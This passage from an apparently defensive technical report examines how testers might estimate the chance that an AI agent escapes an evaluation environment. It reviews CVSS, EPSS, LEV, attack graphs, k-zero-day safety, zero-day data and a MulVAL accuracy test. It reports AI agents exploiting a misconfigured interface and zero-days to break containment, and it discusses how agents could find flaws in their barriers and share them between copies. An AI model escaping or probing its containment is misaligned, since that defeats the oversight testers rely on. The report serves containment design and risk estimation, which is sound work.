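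Aitel (2019), in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, summarises two further criticisms from the CERT/CC paper, which doubted that higher scores correspond to higher risk and thought people were applying CVSS inconsistently. CERT/CC later developed an alternative that uses decision trees to recommend how urgently to act. CERT/CC's *Representing Information* explains that the inputs and outputs are qualitative to avoid moving to numerical calculation without justification. That works for deciding when to repair a flaw, but an attack graph needs numbers to produce a probability.

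Spring later tested the equation with Mell. Twelve members of the CVSS working group compared pairs of vulnerability types and decided which was more severe. The test covered 66 types, which account for 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD. The researchers combined the answers into one ranking by voting, then found the set of scores that fit this ranking and was closest to the official scores. The official scores differed from this set by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

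This is fairly strong evidence that the equation reproduces its maintainers' opinion of severity, which addresses part of the 2018 criticism. But the test used no data on attacks, so it cannot support reading the scores as probabilities.

### Scores and real attacks

If CVSS scores indicated the chance of exploitation, high scores should be much more common among the vulnerabilities that attackers use. *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) tested this by comparing vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited with similar ones that had no record of exploitation.

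"Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies" (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score reduced risk no more than picking flaws at random. Published attack code was a significantly better guide to which flaws to fix, and the best guide was whether an attack was for sale on the black market.

Manion, who contributed to CVSS, cites earlier work by the same researchers and calls patching by base score a bad investment. The abstract of *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* reports no correlation between the scores and exploitation. Bitsight's *CVSS Is a Little Bit of Risk* argues instead that CVSS does measure risk, but noisily.

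According to Manion's figures, about a third of the flaws in the NVD had a high base score under version 2. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites a study in which only 5% of vulnerabilities had a record of exploitation. Even if all of those had high scores, a rough calculation suggests that attackers would have used only about 15% of the high-scoring flaws.

These results are about which flaws attackers choose, but attack graphs use the probability that an attempt succeeds. Criminals may ignore an easy flaw because the software is rare or another flaw is more profitable. Attack complexity may therefore still be a useful measure of difficulty despite the weak association between scores and exploitation, but records of real attacks do not validate the conversions.

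### Disagreement between scorers

People also choose different inputs for the same flaw. In Wunder and colleagues' main study, 196 CVSS users each scored four flaws from a set of eight. The study focused on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, which experts had described as problematic.

An attacker could exploit one of the flaws, in Google Chrome, by getting someone to open malicious content from the internet. About 70% of the participants who scored it called this a network attack, as the official guidance recommends, and 30% called it local. For a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose local, the officially correct answer, and 40% chose network. The researchers' measure of agreement, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.33 for the Chrome flaw and 0.21 for the Acrobat flaw.

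These differences can greatly change a probability estimate. For a flaw that needs user interaction but no account and causes total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, changing the attack vector from network to local lowers the version 3.1 base score from 8.8 to 7.8. In Poolsappasit and colleagues' formula, the same change would reduce the probability by about 60%.

Individuals weren't consistent either. When 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again nine months later, 68% changed a severity rating. Wunder and colleagues also describe an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, in which 384 participants used CVSS version 2 and 38% of the ratings differed in severity from those in the NVD.

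More training might help a little, since 30% of Wunder and colleagues' participants had never read the CVSS documentation. But the researchers found that errors had more to do with problems in CVSS than with the scorers' experience or knowledge. Most participants seemed aware of these problems. Although 80% found CVSS useful, 85% called it inconsistent.

The researchers did not focus on Attack Complexity, the metric that Singhal and Ou convert into a probability, because its correct value depends heavily on how the software is installed. In their main survey, Attack Complexity drew 18 comments about missing context, compared with eight for Attack Vector. Testers who know exactly how their evaluation environment is set up could probably judge Attack Complexity better than an analyst scoring it for all users.

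### Severity and likelihood

Defenders of CVSS can reply that its designers never meant it to measure likelihood. Wunder and colleagues note that FIRST says CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. Risk also depends on who might attack and how much the victim would lose. Manion argues in a talk on CVSS that people wanted free information about risk, found a numerical severity score, and decided it was close enough.

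This is a good defence of CVSS but not of attack graphs that use it as a source of probabilities.

FIRST provides optional metrics that adjust the base score for current threats and for a particular environment. In Manion's figures for flaws that CERT/CC scored under version 2, 47% had a high base score. After CERT/CC made both kinds of adjustment, 8% still had a high score and 62% had a low one. Most attack-graph conversions leave out these adjustments and use only the base metrics.

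The adjustments don't turn the score into a probability. Version 3 multiplies a flaw's score by 0.94 if only demonstration attack code exists, and by 1.0 if a worm is already exploiting the flaw or if the analyst enters no information. Version 4.0 base scores likewise reflect worst-case assumptions about threats and the environment until someone supplies better information, according to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023). This is a sensible precaution when deciding what to repair, but it makes the score a biased starting point for estimating a probability.

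### Measures based on exploitation

Three other sources use evidence of attacks. The first is EPSS, which estimates every day how likely each CVE is to be exploited in the next 30 days. MIRAGE takes its likelihoods of exploitation from EPSS.

EPSS comes from a machine learning model with several thousand inputs, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw remotely. Its training data comes from a small number of security companies that monitor their customers' systems. The third version, from March 2023, was much more accurate than the first two. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Introduces New Metric to Measure Likelihood of Vulnerability Exploits* (2025) reports that a fourth followed in March 2025.

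Mell and Spring point out two limits of EPSS. It counts exploitation attempts whether or not they succeed, so a flaw can score highly because many attackers are trying it against machines that are no longer vulnerable. It also doesn't take past exploitation as an input. Its developers tried adding this information, but the model came to depend on it and gave low scores to every flaw without a recorded attack. They left it out to keep the model predictive, and they advise users who have evidence of exploitation to rely on that over the EPSS score.

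Evidence of exploitation is available in lists of known exploited vulnerabilities. The best-known list comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). To be on it, a flaw must have a CVE number, be relevant to US government systems or critical infrastructure, and have a patch or another remedy. In December 2024 the list had 1,228 entries, about 0.5% of all CVEs. Every flaw on the list has been exploited, but flaws missing from it may have been exploited too.

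Mell and Spring proposed a third measure, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), to help find what such lists miss. LEV estimates the chance that someone has already been seen exploiting a flaw. It divides the time since the flaw's first EPSS score into 30-day periods and combines the scores from the start of each period:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ is the EPSS score for the first period, *p*₂ the score for the second, and so on. If the last period is shorter than 30 days, its score is reduced. The result is a lower bound because EPSS tends to underestimate the chance of exploitation for flaws that attackers have used before.

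One example is a flaw in SupportCandy, an add-on for the WordPress website software. Its EPSS score never exceeded 0.16 at the start of any period, but its LEV was 0.70 after 20 periods, because a low chance of exploitation each month can add up to a high chance over many months.

The formula has the same weakness as many attack-graph calculations. Mell and Spring acknowledge that if the formula wrongly treats scores as independent, combining many of them could magnify small errors. They say the margin of error is unknown and ask companies for data to test the measure. LEV also cannot replace the lists, because even selecting every flaw with an LEV above 0.1 captured no more than 60% of the flaws on CISA's list.

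"Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities" suggests taking the highest of three numbers for each flaw: its EPSS score, its LEV, and 1 if it is on a list of exploited vulnerabilities. This is reasonable for deciding what to repair first. It would be wrong to use the result as the probability that a step in an attack graph succeeds, because an exploit that has worked somewhere isn't certain to work on every machine.

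### One agent and one host

An escape estimate requires the chance that a particular agent with a particular token budget succeeds against a particular host, which none of the four measures gives.

| Measure | What it describes | What is missing for an escape estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | Severity of a flaw in general | Any measured chance of success |
| EPSS | Chance that someone will be seen attempting to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | Whether the attempt succeeds, and whether this agent could do it |
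| List of exploited vulnerabilities | Whether someone has exploited the flaw | How often attempts succeed, and against which settings |
| LEV | Chance that someone has already been seen exploiting the flaw | The same information that EPSS lacks |

EPSS is the only one of these that predicts future events as a probability, but it depends on which flaws interest attackers around the world, so it may not be a good substitute for CVSS here. A flaw in an uncommon program for isolating containers might have an EPSS score of 0.01 because few organisations use the program, even if an agent inside such a container could exploit it easily. Another flaw might score 0.9 because attackers are trying it everywhere, even if a setting on the agent's host blocks the attack completely.

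EPSS may also be less informative about escapes than about network attacks. An attack inside a single machine could be harder for a monitoring company to detect than one that arrives from the internet. If so, EPSS would underestimate how often attackers exploit local flaws, which are the flaws that matter most to an agent that already has access.

The probability of exploiting the same CVE can vary greatly between hosts. *CVSS is dead to us*, on daniel.haxx.se, raises this objection from the perspective of a developer whose internet transfer software runs in countless environments. A general CVSS score has to cover all of them, whereas an evaluation environment has one set of versions and settings.

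### Flaws without a score

All of these measures require a CVE record, and most misconfigurations have none because there is no faulty software for a developer to fix. For example, a list of software flaws would not have included the misconfigured control interface that o1 used in 2024.

NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, has published separate scoring systems for insecure settings and for the misuse of legitimate features. Like CVSS, these systems measure severity. An attack graph can include a misconfiguration if the graph's rules cover it, but the analyst has to get the probability of exploitation from another source.

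The boundary between flaws and settings is not always clear. Wunder and colleagues included two weaknesses in their study that cause no damage by themselves, including a missing protective setting for a website. Under the official rules, such weaknesses should have a severity of zero, but the NVD contains several of them, and the study's participants scored them inconsistently.

CVE records can also lack the details that an attack-graph program needs. For years, NIST tried to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE. CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST processed almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, more than in any previous year, but could not clear a backlog that had been growing since early 2024.

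On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to process every CVE (NIST, 2026). It now gives priority to known exploited flaws, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software (VPNCentral, *NIST shifts NVD to a risk-based model as CVE volume keeps climbing*, 2026). The NVD still lists other CVEs, but NIST has not scheduled work on them or on the backlog from before March 2026. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has already provided one.

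For an attack graph, a missing product list is worse than a missing score, because an analyst can replace the score with a guess or a range. Without a product list, a program that relies on the NVD may fail to match the flaw to the software on a host, and the graph will then have no step for it. NIST accepts requests to process particular CVEs, so testers could submit those that affect software in their evaluation environment, but they would first have to know which records were incomplete.

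Some flaws have a patch but no CVE record. A developer may fix a bug without realising that it was a security problem, or without requesting a CVE. Machines still running the older version remain vulnerable, but a scanner that searches for CVEs won't detect the flaw. It isn't a zero-day, because a patch is available, and CVSS, EPSS and the lists don't cover it, because it has no CVE. An estimate that adds an allowance for zero-days to a graph of known CVEs would therefore omit it.

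## How unknown vulnerabilities enter the estimate

An attack graph built only from a scanner's findings contains no zero-days, so a probability calculated from it does not account for them. Some researchers assume that a program has an unknown flaw and work out what an attacker could then reach. Others count the unknown flaws an attack would need, or give each one a probability.

### Hypothetical flaws in MulVAL

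Ou and colleagues included a "what if" analysis in the 2005 version of MulVAL. They imagined an administrator asking, "Will my network still be secure if two CERT advisories arrive tomorrow?" A CERT advisory was a public warning about a newly discovered flaw. To ask this kind of question, the user adds a fact such as:

`bugHyp(webServer, httpd, remoteExploit, privEscalation)`

MulVAL then includes a hypothetical flaw in the web server's `httpd` program that a remote attacker can use to gain privileges. Two extra rules derive the facts that a scanner and a vulnerability database would normally supply from this hypothetical flaw, and the rest of the deduction works as usual.

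A short routine supposes that two programs are flawed, checks whether the security policy still holds, and repeats this for every other pair, so the user doesn't have to choose the flaws. Each supposed flaw exists on every machine that runs the program, which is realistic because machines with the same software usually have the same flaws. If no pair leads to a violation, the network can withstand any two hypothetical flaws. But in the real network with 700 users in the same paper, the flaw in libpng was enough by itself to expose the project plan.

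The number of combinations grows quickly as more flaws are considered together. With 20 programs, there are 20 single flaws to try, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. For an artificial network of 1,000 machines running 20 programs, MulVAL took 12 seconds to try every single flaw and 273 seconds to try every pair. Ou and colleagues found these times acceptable because an administrator can run the analysis before anyone discovers a flaw.

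The main attraction of this method is that nobody has to guess how likely a flaw is. But it gives only a yes-or-no answer. A supposed flaw also has to fit one of MulVAL's rules, so supposing more flaws won't reveal a way out that the rules omit. The answer can also be trivial, because an agent under test needs only one supposed flaw in the kernel to take full control of its machine.

### Counting the zero-days an attack needs

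*k-Zero Day Safety* (2010), by Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, measures a network's security by *k*, the smallest number of distinct zero-days an attacker would need to reach a given asset, such as full control of a server. A network that would fail after one zero-day is weaker than a network that would fail only after three. Wang and his co-authors completed a longer version of the paper in 2013.

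The attack graph for this metric contains known flaws and placeholders for unknown ones. Every service that accepts network connections gets a placeholder, and so does every firewall or other program that restricts access. To exploit a placeholder flaw, the attacker needs some access to a machine that can connect to the service. Because nobody knows what an unknown flaw would allow, Wang and colleagues assume that exploiting one could give the attacker any privilege on the target machine.

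Known flaws don't add to *k*, so *k* is 0 if they are enough to reach the asset. A misconfiguration can have the same effect. In 2024, o1 reached files through a misconfigured control interface. For those files, *k* would have been 0 if someone had recorded the setting.

For an asset *a*, the definition is

*k*(*a*) = min { *d*(*q*) : *q* is a sequence of attack steps that leads to *a* }.

Here *d*(*q*) is the number of distinct zero-days in the sequence *q*. More exactly, it is the size of the largest set of zero-day exploits in *q* in which no two count as the same.

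Two exploits count as the same if they use the same unknown flaw, as when two machines run the same login service. They also count as the same if nothing isolates a service, so that taking it over automatically gives the attacker a higher privilege on that machine. If a sandbox or virtual machine does isolate the service, breaking out counts as one more zero-day. This part of the metric is the closest to containment, but it does not describe how the attacker breaks out, so a weak barrier and a strong one would each add one to *k*.

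#### A worked example

Wang and colleagues illustrate the metric with two machines behind a firewall. The outer machine offers a web service and a login service. The inner machine offers the same login service, but the firewall blocks incoming connections to it. An attacker on the internet wants full control of the inner machine. None of the software has a known flaw, so an ordinary attack graph contains no route to the goal.

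The administrator can add a filter on the outer machine that lets only certain addresses contact its login service. Because the ordinary graph already shows the network as secure, the filter looks unnecessary. Counting zero-days gives a different result:

| Route to the inner machine | Zero-days needed without the filter | Zero-days needed with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Outer web service, then inner login service | 2 | 2 |
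| Outer login service, then inner login service | 1 | 2 |
| Firewall, then inner login service | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest number (*k*) | 1 | 2 |

Without the filter, a single flaw in the login service works on both machines. With the filter, an attacker who takes that route also needs a flaw in the filter.

The benefit depends on where the attacker starts. In the 2010 paper, an insider who already has access to the outer machine can attack the inner login service directly, so one zero-day is enough even with the filter in place. An agent under test also starts inside, so the outer barriers should not add to the number of zero-days it needs.

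#### Calculating *k*

To calculate *k*, an analyst can work backwards from the asset to list every minimal set of exploits that reaches it, then count the distinct zero-days in each set and take the smallest number. The list can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Wang and colleagues prove that calculating *k* is at least as hard as finding the attack with the fewest steps, which is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast on every graph.

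Checking whether *k* reaches a small threshold is much easier. To find out whether an attacker needs at least three zero-days, a program searches forward from the starting point for a way to reach the asset with two. At each stage it adds everything the attacker can gain from known flaws, and it abandons a branch when both zero-days are used up. For a fixed threshold, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. A tester may only need to know whether escape requires at least two or three separate zero-days.

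Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues object in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2013) that the method also assumes someone has already generated a complete attack graph. Both problems are worst for large networks, so they matter less for an evaluation environment with a few machines.

#### Changes that do not help

The 2013 paper uses small invented networks to show that common security advice can fail. In one of them, three web servers run the same software and each can reach a protected machine. Replacing the software on two of the servers would prevent one flaw from compromising all three, but *k* would stay the same because an attacker has to pass through only one server.

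In another example, *k* depends on where a file server's backup is placed. An attacker needs two zero-days to take over the original (*k* = 2), and would have to take over both copies to destroy the data. If the backup runs the same file-sharing service in a similar position, the same flaw works on both and *k* remains 2. Placing the backup behind a different chain of services raises *k* to 3. Placing it next to a web server with a known flaw opens a new route to the original and lowers *k* to 1.

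Removing known flaws does not always help either. In a network where the attacker needs four zero-days (*k* = 4), leaving an unneeded remote-control service running on one machine does not change *k*. If that service has a known flaw, *k* falls to 3. A known flaw in a file-transfer service elsewhere in the network does not change *k*, because the shortest attacks do not need it.

### What a count leaves out

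Wang and colleagues counted zero-days because critics had argued that nobody could measure them. The 2010 paper gives the critics' reasons. Software flaws are less predictable than hardware faults, so knowing a program well does not reveal how many flaws it has. Attackers appear to find flaws through a chaotic process. Existing scores measure how hard it is to exploit a known flaw, not how hard it is to find an unknown one.

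They reply that a larger number of zero-days is less likely to be available to one attacker at the same time on the same network. If each zero-day were available with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of having all *k* would be *p*ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. They mention this calculation but do not rely on it, and the metric ranks networks without requiring a value for *p*.

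This ranking can be wrong because it treats all zero-days alike. An environment that requires two flaws in poorly tested software to escape scores higher than one that requires a single flaw in a small, heavily examined hypervisor. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest weighting types of flaw differently, since people generally consider some operating systems more secure than others.

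The count also ignores how many routes there are. A network with one route that needs two zero-days has the same *k* as a network with fifty such routes, though an attacker has many more chances to find a usable pair in the second. Calculating *k* also doesn't establish how large it needs to be. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked industrial control systems, used four zero-days. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring a larger *k* when more zero-days are in circulation, if their number can be estimated.

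The analyst has to judge which machines an insider might already control and which programs are similar enough to share a flaw. Cautious judgements lower *k*, and if the analyst assumes an insider on every machine, no network can resist even one zero-day. Wang and colleagues had not tested the metric on real attacks. They explain that a test would need detailed records of the attacks and the networks, down to each machine's settings, and that this data was not available.

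### Giving a zero-day a probability

The 2010 paper proposes using a probability when the analyst is unsure whether two services share a flaw. The metric then becomes an expected number of zero-days. Suppose an attack goes through two services that have a 50% chance of sharing a flaw. The attacker is equally likely to need one zero-day or two, so the expected number is 1.5.

*Network Diversity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) goes further and gives the zero-days themselves a probability, in order to measure how much a network benefits from using different kinds of software. It puts the chance that an attacker can exploit a given type of service at 0.08. An attacker who can do so has a 0.9 chance of succeeding against any particular machine running that service.

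An attacker may have to get through two web services in a row. If the services run different software, the chance of passing both is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 in the paper's simplest calculation. If they run the same software, the chance is 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072, about 11 times higher.

That calculation assumes a fixed order, but an attacker may be able to reach the two services in either order. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a node to the Bayesian network for each type of software, representing whether the attacker can exploit it. Homer and colleagues had added similar nodes for known flaws. The effect of using different software then depends on the layout:

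| Layout | Same software | Different software |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker must exploit both services | 0.065 | 0.0064 |
| The attacker can exploit either service | 0.079 | 0.154 |

Using different software for the two services makes the attack about ten times less likely to succeed when the attacker has to get through both. When getting through either one is enough, it makes success almost twice as likely, because the attacker has two separate chances to know a usable flaw. This supports using different software for containment barriers that stand one behind another, but not for parallel ways out of the same environment.

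#### Where 0.08 comes from

The value of 0.08 is weakly justified. Zhang and colleagues use CVSS to describe a zero-day as a flaw with no remedy, an unconfirmed report and "a maximum overall base score". They say this gives a nominal value of 0.8, which they convert to a probability of 0.08. They consider this reasonably low for a zero-day because the lowest score then on record was 1.7.

The word "maximum" appears to be a slip, since the maximum base score is 10 and 0.8 is the lowest nonzero score that the version 2 formula can produce. The probability is therefore the lowest nonzero severity score divided by ten, and it isn't based on any data about zero-days. A low probability also makes the environment look safer, so the choice is not cautious for an escape estimate. Zhang and colleagues present the 0.9 chance of reusing an exploit as an example and give no grounds for it.

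They intend 0.08 only as a default. Where possible, they would give each type of software its own probability, based on experience such as the number of flaws already found in it. They also warn that any wrong assumption about attackers' abilities may weaken security.

Their main result is a ratio of two probabilities calculated with the same default, so it is less sensitive to the default than a single probability, which is what an escape estimate is. If an agent needs two distinct zero-days, a default of 0.08 for each gives a 0.6% chance of having both. A default of 0.01 gives 0.01%, and a default of 0.3 gives 9%.

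Zhang and colleagues tested their metrics on simulated worms and attackers, repeating each simulation 500 times. Using more kinds of software protected the network better when attackers could initially reach 10% of the possible targets than when they could reach 50%. The researchers drew the simulated attackers' abilities from a standard statistical distribution, not from observations of real attackers, so the tests do not support any particular probability for a zero-day.

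#### Whether two programs share a flaw

Both *k* and the probabilities in *Network Diversity* depend on which programs share flaws. Zhang and colleagues studied this by comparing versions of the Chrome browser. Two versions published within ten minutes of each other, but from different development branches, differed in 9,338 files and about 959,000 lines. They were 87.5% similar measured by unchanged files and 93.7% similar measured by unchanged lines. Two versions from the same branch differed in only three files.

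Code similarity is an imperfect measure of shared flaws. A flaw in an unchanged line usually affects both versions, but changing one line can remove a flaw or create one. The two Chrome versions might share nearly all of their flaws, or they might not share the one that matters.

### How long zero-days last

Better probabilities would need data on real zero-days, which is scarce because people who hold them keep them secret. The research organisation RAND obtained such data from a private research group. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) describes the dataset, which covers 207 exploits and their vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016. The group's identity is secret, so RAND calls it BUSBY. RAND treats the group as a stand-in for a government with hacking capabilities. Of the flaws, 55 were in Microsoft's software and 39 were in Linux.

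The researchers estimated how long a zero-day stays unknown to the public. Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so the researchers used survival analysis, which is also used in medical trials when some patients are still alive at the end. They estimated that a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

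They also measured how often someone else found and published a flaw that the group already had:

| Period | Flaws that others found and published |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.87% |
| 1 year | 5.7% |
| 14 years | 40% |

Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) gives a median of 22 days from discovering a vulnerability to writing an exploit for it, and in Ablon's figures more than 70% of exploits took a month or less.

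At least 76 of the exploits were local, slightly more than the 71 that worked remotely. Ablon notes that virtual machines and hypervisors are not necessarily an effective defence against the flaws in this collection.

#### Limits of the data

The sample is small and comes from one group, and Ablon says the results apply only to similar collections. The researchers found no statistically significant link between a flaw's characteristics and its lifetime, which they thought was probably due to a lack of data. An analyst therefore cannot use the study to give a kernel flaw a different lifetime from a browser flaw. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that Brown, of the vulnerability research company Exodus, put the average lifetime much lower, nearer one year.

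Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study measured how often flaws became public. Critics of government secrecy worry more about rivals finding the same flaw and also keeping it secret, and public records do not show how often that happens.

A more basic problem for an escape estimate is that the collection contains only flaws the group found. It omits the programs the group searched without success, so nobody can use it to calculate the chance that a given program contains a usable zero-day. RAND's news release, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), includes the judgement that any serious attacker can probably obtain a zero-day for almost any target. If that is right, 0.08 is far too low for an attacker with enough money and time.

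According to the same release, the market price of a zero-day depends mostly on its inherent value and scarcity, not on the labour that went into it. A high price is therefore weak evidence that a flaw took a lot of effort to find.

#### Attacks that people discovered later

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) studied zero-days that attackers had used. They searched records from 11 million Windows computers for malicious files that exploited a flaw before its public disclosure. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. The method could only find attacks that left a recognisable file and exploited a flaw that eventually became public, so it missed an unknown number of others.

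Google's researchers counted 98 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2023 and 75 in 2024. These counts cover all kinds of software worldwide and include only the exploits that defenders noticed. Like the RAND data, they are limited to human attackers with their own targets. A government that already has one way into a system has little reason to look for another, whereas testers may instruct an agent to keep looking until its token budget runs out.

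### How fast AI finds new flaws

AI could make these historical rates obsolete. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. Firefox is a difficult target because researchers have examined it closely for many years.

An agent that finds a flaw may not be able to exploit it. Anthropic also had Opus 4.6 try to turn the Firefox flaws into working attacks. It succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, even though the test browser lacked some of the usual protections. In April the company repeated the exercise with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which produced a working attack 181 times. A probability based on the March results for Opus 4.6 would have been badly out of date within weeks.

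In these searches, the program's source code was public, and researchers guided the work and checked the results. An agent in an evaluation environment may not have the source code of the barrier around it, and it has to test its ideas without crashing its own machine. But one of the containment failures of 2026, at OpenAI, involved a zero-day, so agents have also used unknown flaws outside such exercises.

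Faster discovery can strengthen or weaken containment. Developers can use the same models to find and repair flaws before an agent encounters them, but this helps testers only if they install the repairs. If models find flaws faster than developers can repair them, the number of flaws that some model can exploit will rise, and a given value of *k* will offer less protection.

### Whether a flaw exists and whether the agent finds it

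A single probability for a zero-day combines two uncertainties. The first is whether the software contains a flaw that would let the agent out, and the answer is the same for every agent and every attempt. The second is whether a particular agent would find and exploit such a flaw, which depends on its ability, tools and token budget.

The published methods mostly don't separate whether a flaw exists from whether the attacker can use it. MulVAL's hypothetical analysis assumes both. The metric *k* counts each zero-day as one unit, whichever of the two is in doubt. In Zhang and colleagues' model, 0.08 is the chance that an attacker can exploit a type of software. That chance would be low if flaws were rare, or if they were common but hard to find.

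RAND's data also cannot show whether software flaws are plentiful or hard to find. Ablon notes that either could explain why vulnerabilities have long lifetimes and are rarely rediscovered, since two groups seldom find the same flaw when there are very many. A capable agent that searches faster than people will probably find a flaw if they are plentiful, but it may search for a long time without success if they are few and hard to find.

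The difference also affects repeated attempts. Suppose a barrier has a 50% chance of containing a usable flaw, and an agent would find that flaw in 10% of its attempts. The chance of escape in one attempt is then 5%. Treating a hundred attempts as independent would give a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The correct answer is about 50%, because the agent can't escape if the flaw isn't there, however many times it tries.

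Failed attempts are evidence about both questions. In the same example, the chance that the barrier has a flaw this agent could find falls from 50% to about 11% after 20 failures. The 11% does not apply to a stronger model, which might find flaws that this agent would never notice. The failures make it reasonable to expect that more attempts by the same agent will also fail, but they do not show that the barrier is free of flaws.

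When several copies of an environment use the same version of a barrier, a flaw in one copy is present in all of them. Once one agent finds the flaw, the others are much more likely to escape if they can share what they learn, or if they run on the same model and tend to search in the same places.

### Comparing the options

The options differ in what they ask of the analyst and in what they leave unanswered.

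| Option | Published example | What it gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Hypothetical flaws in MulVAL | What an attacker could reach if certain flaws existed | No indication of how likely the flaws are |
| Count | *k*-zero day safety | The smallest number of discoveries an attack needs | Easy and difficult discoveries count the same |
| Fixed probability | The 0.08 in *Network Diversity* | A number that fits into a Bayesian attack graph | No evidence for the number |
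| Range | The experts' ranges that Murray and colleagues used for attack steps | An answer that includes the analyst's uncertainty | The range may be too wide to support a decision |

Scenarios are useful for design decisions. If a tester assumes one flaw in the kernel and finds that the agent could then reach the internet, the tester knows that the kernel is the only barrier and can add another behind it. This conclusion doesn't depend on how good the agent is, so it remains valid when a developer replaces the model. If somebody later discovers such a flaw, the tester has already worked out the consequences.

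The count *k* is useful for comparing two designs that use similar software, because the assumption that all zero-days are equally hard to find causes the least error there. It also shows when two barriers that look separate share a flaw. It is a poor basis for claiming that an environment is safe, because *k* stays the same when agents' ability to find flaws changes.

The reasons for using a fixed probability are mainly practical. A Bayesian attack graph needs a probability at every node, and leaving zero-days out means choosing zero, which is certainly wrong. A default also treats every design the same, so an analyst cannot quietly favour one. But 0.08 looks like a measurement once it is part of a longer calculation, and readers cannot tell from the final figure that 0.08 came from the bottom of a severity scale.

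A range avoids that false precision. Suppose an analyst thinks an agent has a 1% to 50% chance of finding and using a flaw in a given barrier. With one barrier, the chance of escape has the same range. With two barriers that share no flaws, the range is 0.01% to 25% if success against one doesn't change the chance of success against the other. Such a result cannot support a claim that escape is unlikely. But it shows that unknown flaws are the main source of uncertainty, because better probabilities for known flaws would not narrow the range.

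## How well attack-graph predictions have matched real intrusions

Most papers on attack graphs measure how fast a program builds the graph or work through an invented example. Few test the graph's predictions against actual attempts to break in. Sommestad and Sandström did this for MulVAL in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (2015). Attackers took over machines that MulVAL had ruled out at more than three times the rate of machines it had marked as vulnerable.

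### The test of MulVAL

The test took place on a cyber range, a large set of virtual machines for practising attacks safely. Sommestad and Sandström monitored 199 machines belonging to eight fictitious organisations. The machines ran ordinary Windows and Linux software, but in older versions than a typical company would use. Scripts based on the records of 17 real users simulated the employees, opening every attachment and clicking every link they received.

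Two teams, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the Swedish armed forces, attacked the networks for 48 hours in November 2012, looking for secret keys hidden in them. Both used only public tools and publicly known exploits. They made 134 attempts to break in and gained full control of 40 machines.

MulVAL used the networks' configuration files, their firewall rules and the results of Nexpose, a commercial vulnerability scanner, to derive which machines an attacker on the internet could fully control.

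| MulVAL's prediction | Attackers gained full control | Attackers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Possible (80 machines) | 6 | 74 |
| Impossible (119 machines) | 34 | 85 |

The attackers compromised 8% of the machines that the attack-graph tool MulVAL predicted they would, and 29% of the rest. MulVAL's 80 predictions included only 6 of the 40 compromised machines, whereas 80 machines picked at random would have included about 16.

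The 34 misses had two causes. First, Nexpose did not report the flaws that the attackers had used. When the researchers added those flaws by hand, MulVAL predicted only 7 more of the machines. For the other 27, its output showed that an attacker could run code but not gain full control. This was the second cause, because the version they tested treated remote exploits as giving only ordinary access, but these flaws gave full control at once. After the researchers corrected this as well, MulVAL predicted all 40 successes, or all but one according to the paper's conclusion.

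These corrections suggest that MulVAL's logic works when its inputs are right, but the researchers knew what to correct only because the attacks had already happened. When they counted any ability to run code as a compromise, MulVAL flagged all 40 machines that attackers had compromised, but also the vast majority of those they hadn't.

The 74 false alarms are harder to interpret, because a machine that wasn't taken over in two days of attacks may still be vulnerable. The teams sometimes scanned a machine and found nothing worth trying, and they rarely tried the reliable exploits on MulVAL's paths. The 34 misses are clearer errors, because MulVAL classified those machines as impossible to take over, which was wrong even if "possible" means only a chance above zero.

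Sommestad and Sandström partly accept the objection that this was really a test of the scanner, but they point out that researchers have promoted attack graphs as useful because they can run automatically on scanner results. The mistake about privileges also came from MulVAL, not the scanner. Sommestad and Sandström answer a second objection, that the networks were unrealistically vulnerable, by saying that old, well-known flaws should have been the easiest to predict.

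One of the seven flaws that Nexpose missed, CVE-2008-4250 in Windows, accounted for 24 of the 40 compromised machines. The sample is therefore smaller than it looks, and the exact percentages might be very different on another set of machines. The researchers advise caution for similar reasons and ask for more tests, but no one appears to have published a repeat of theirs.

### What scanners miss and what they overstate

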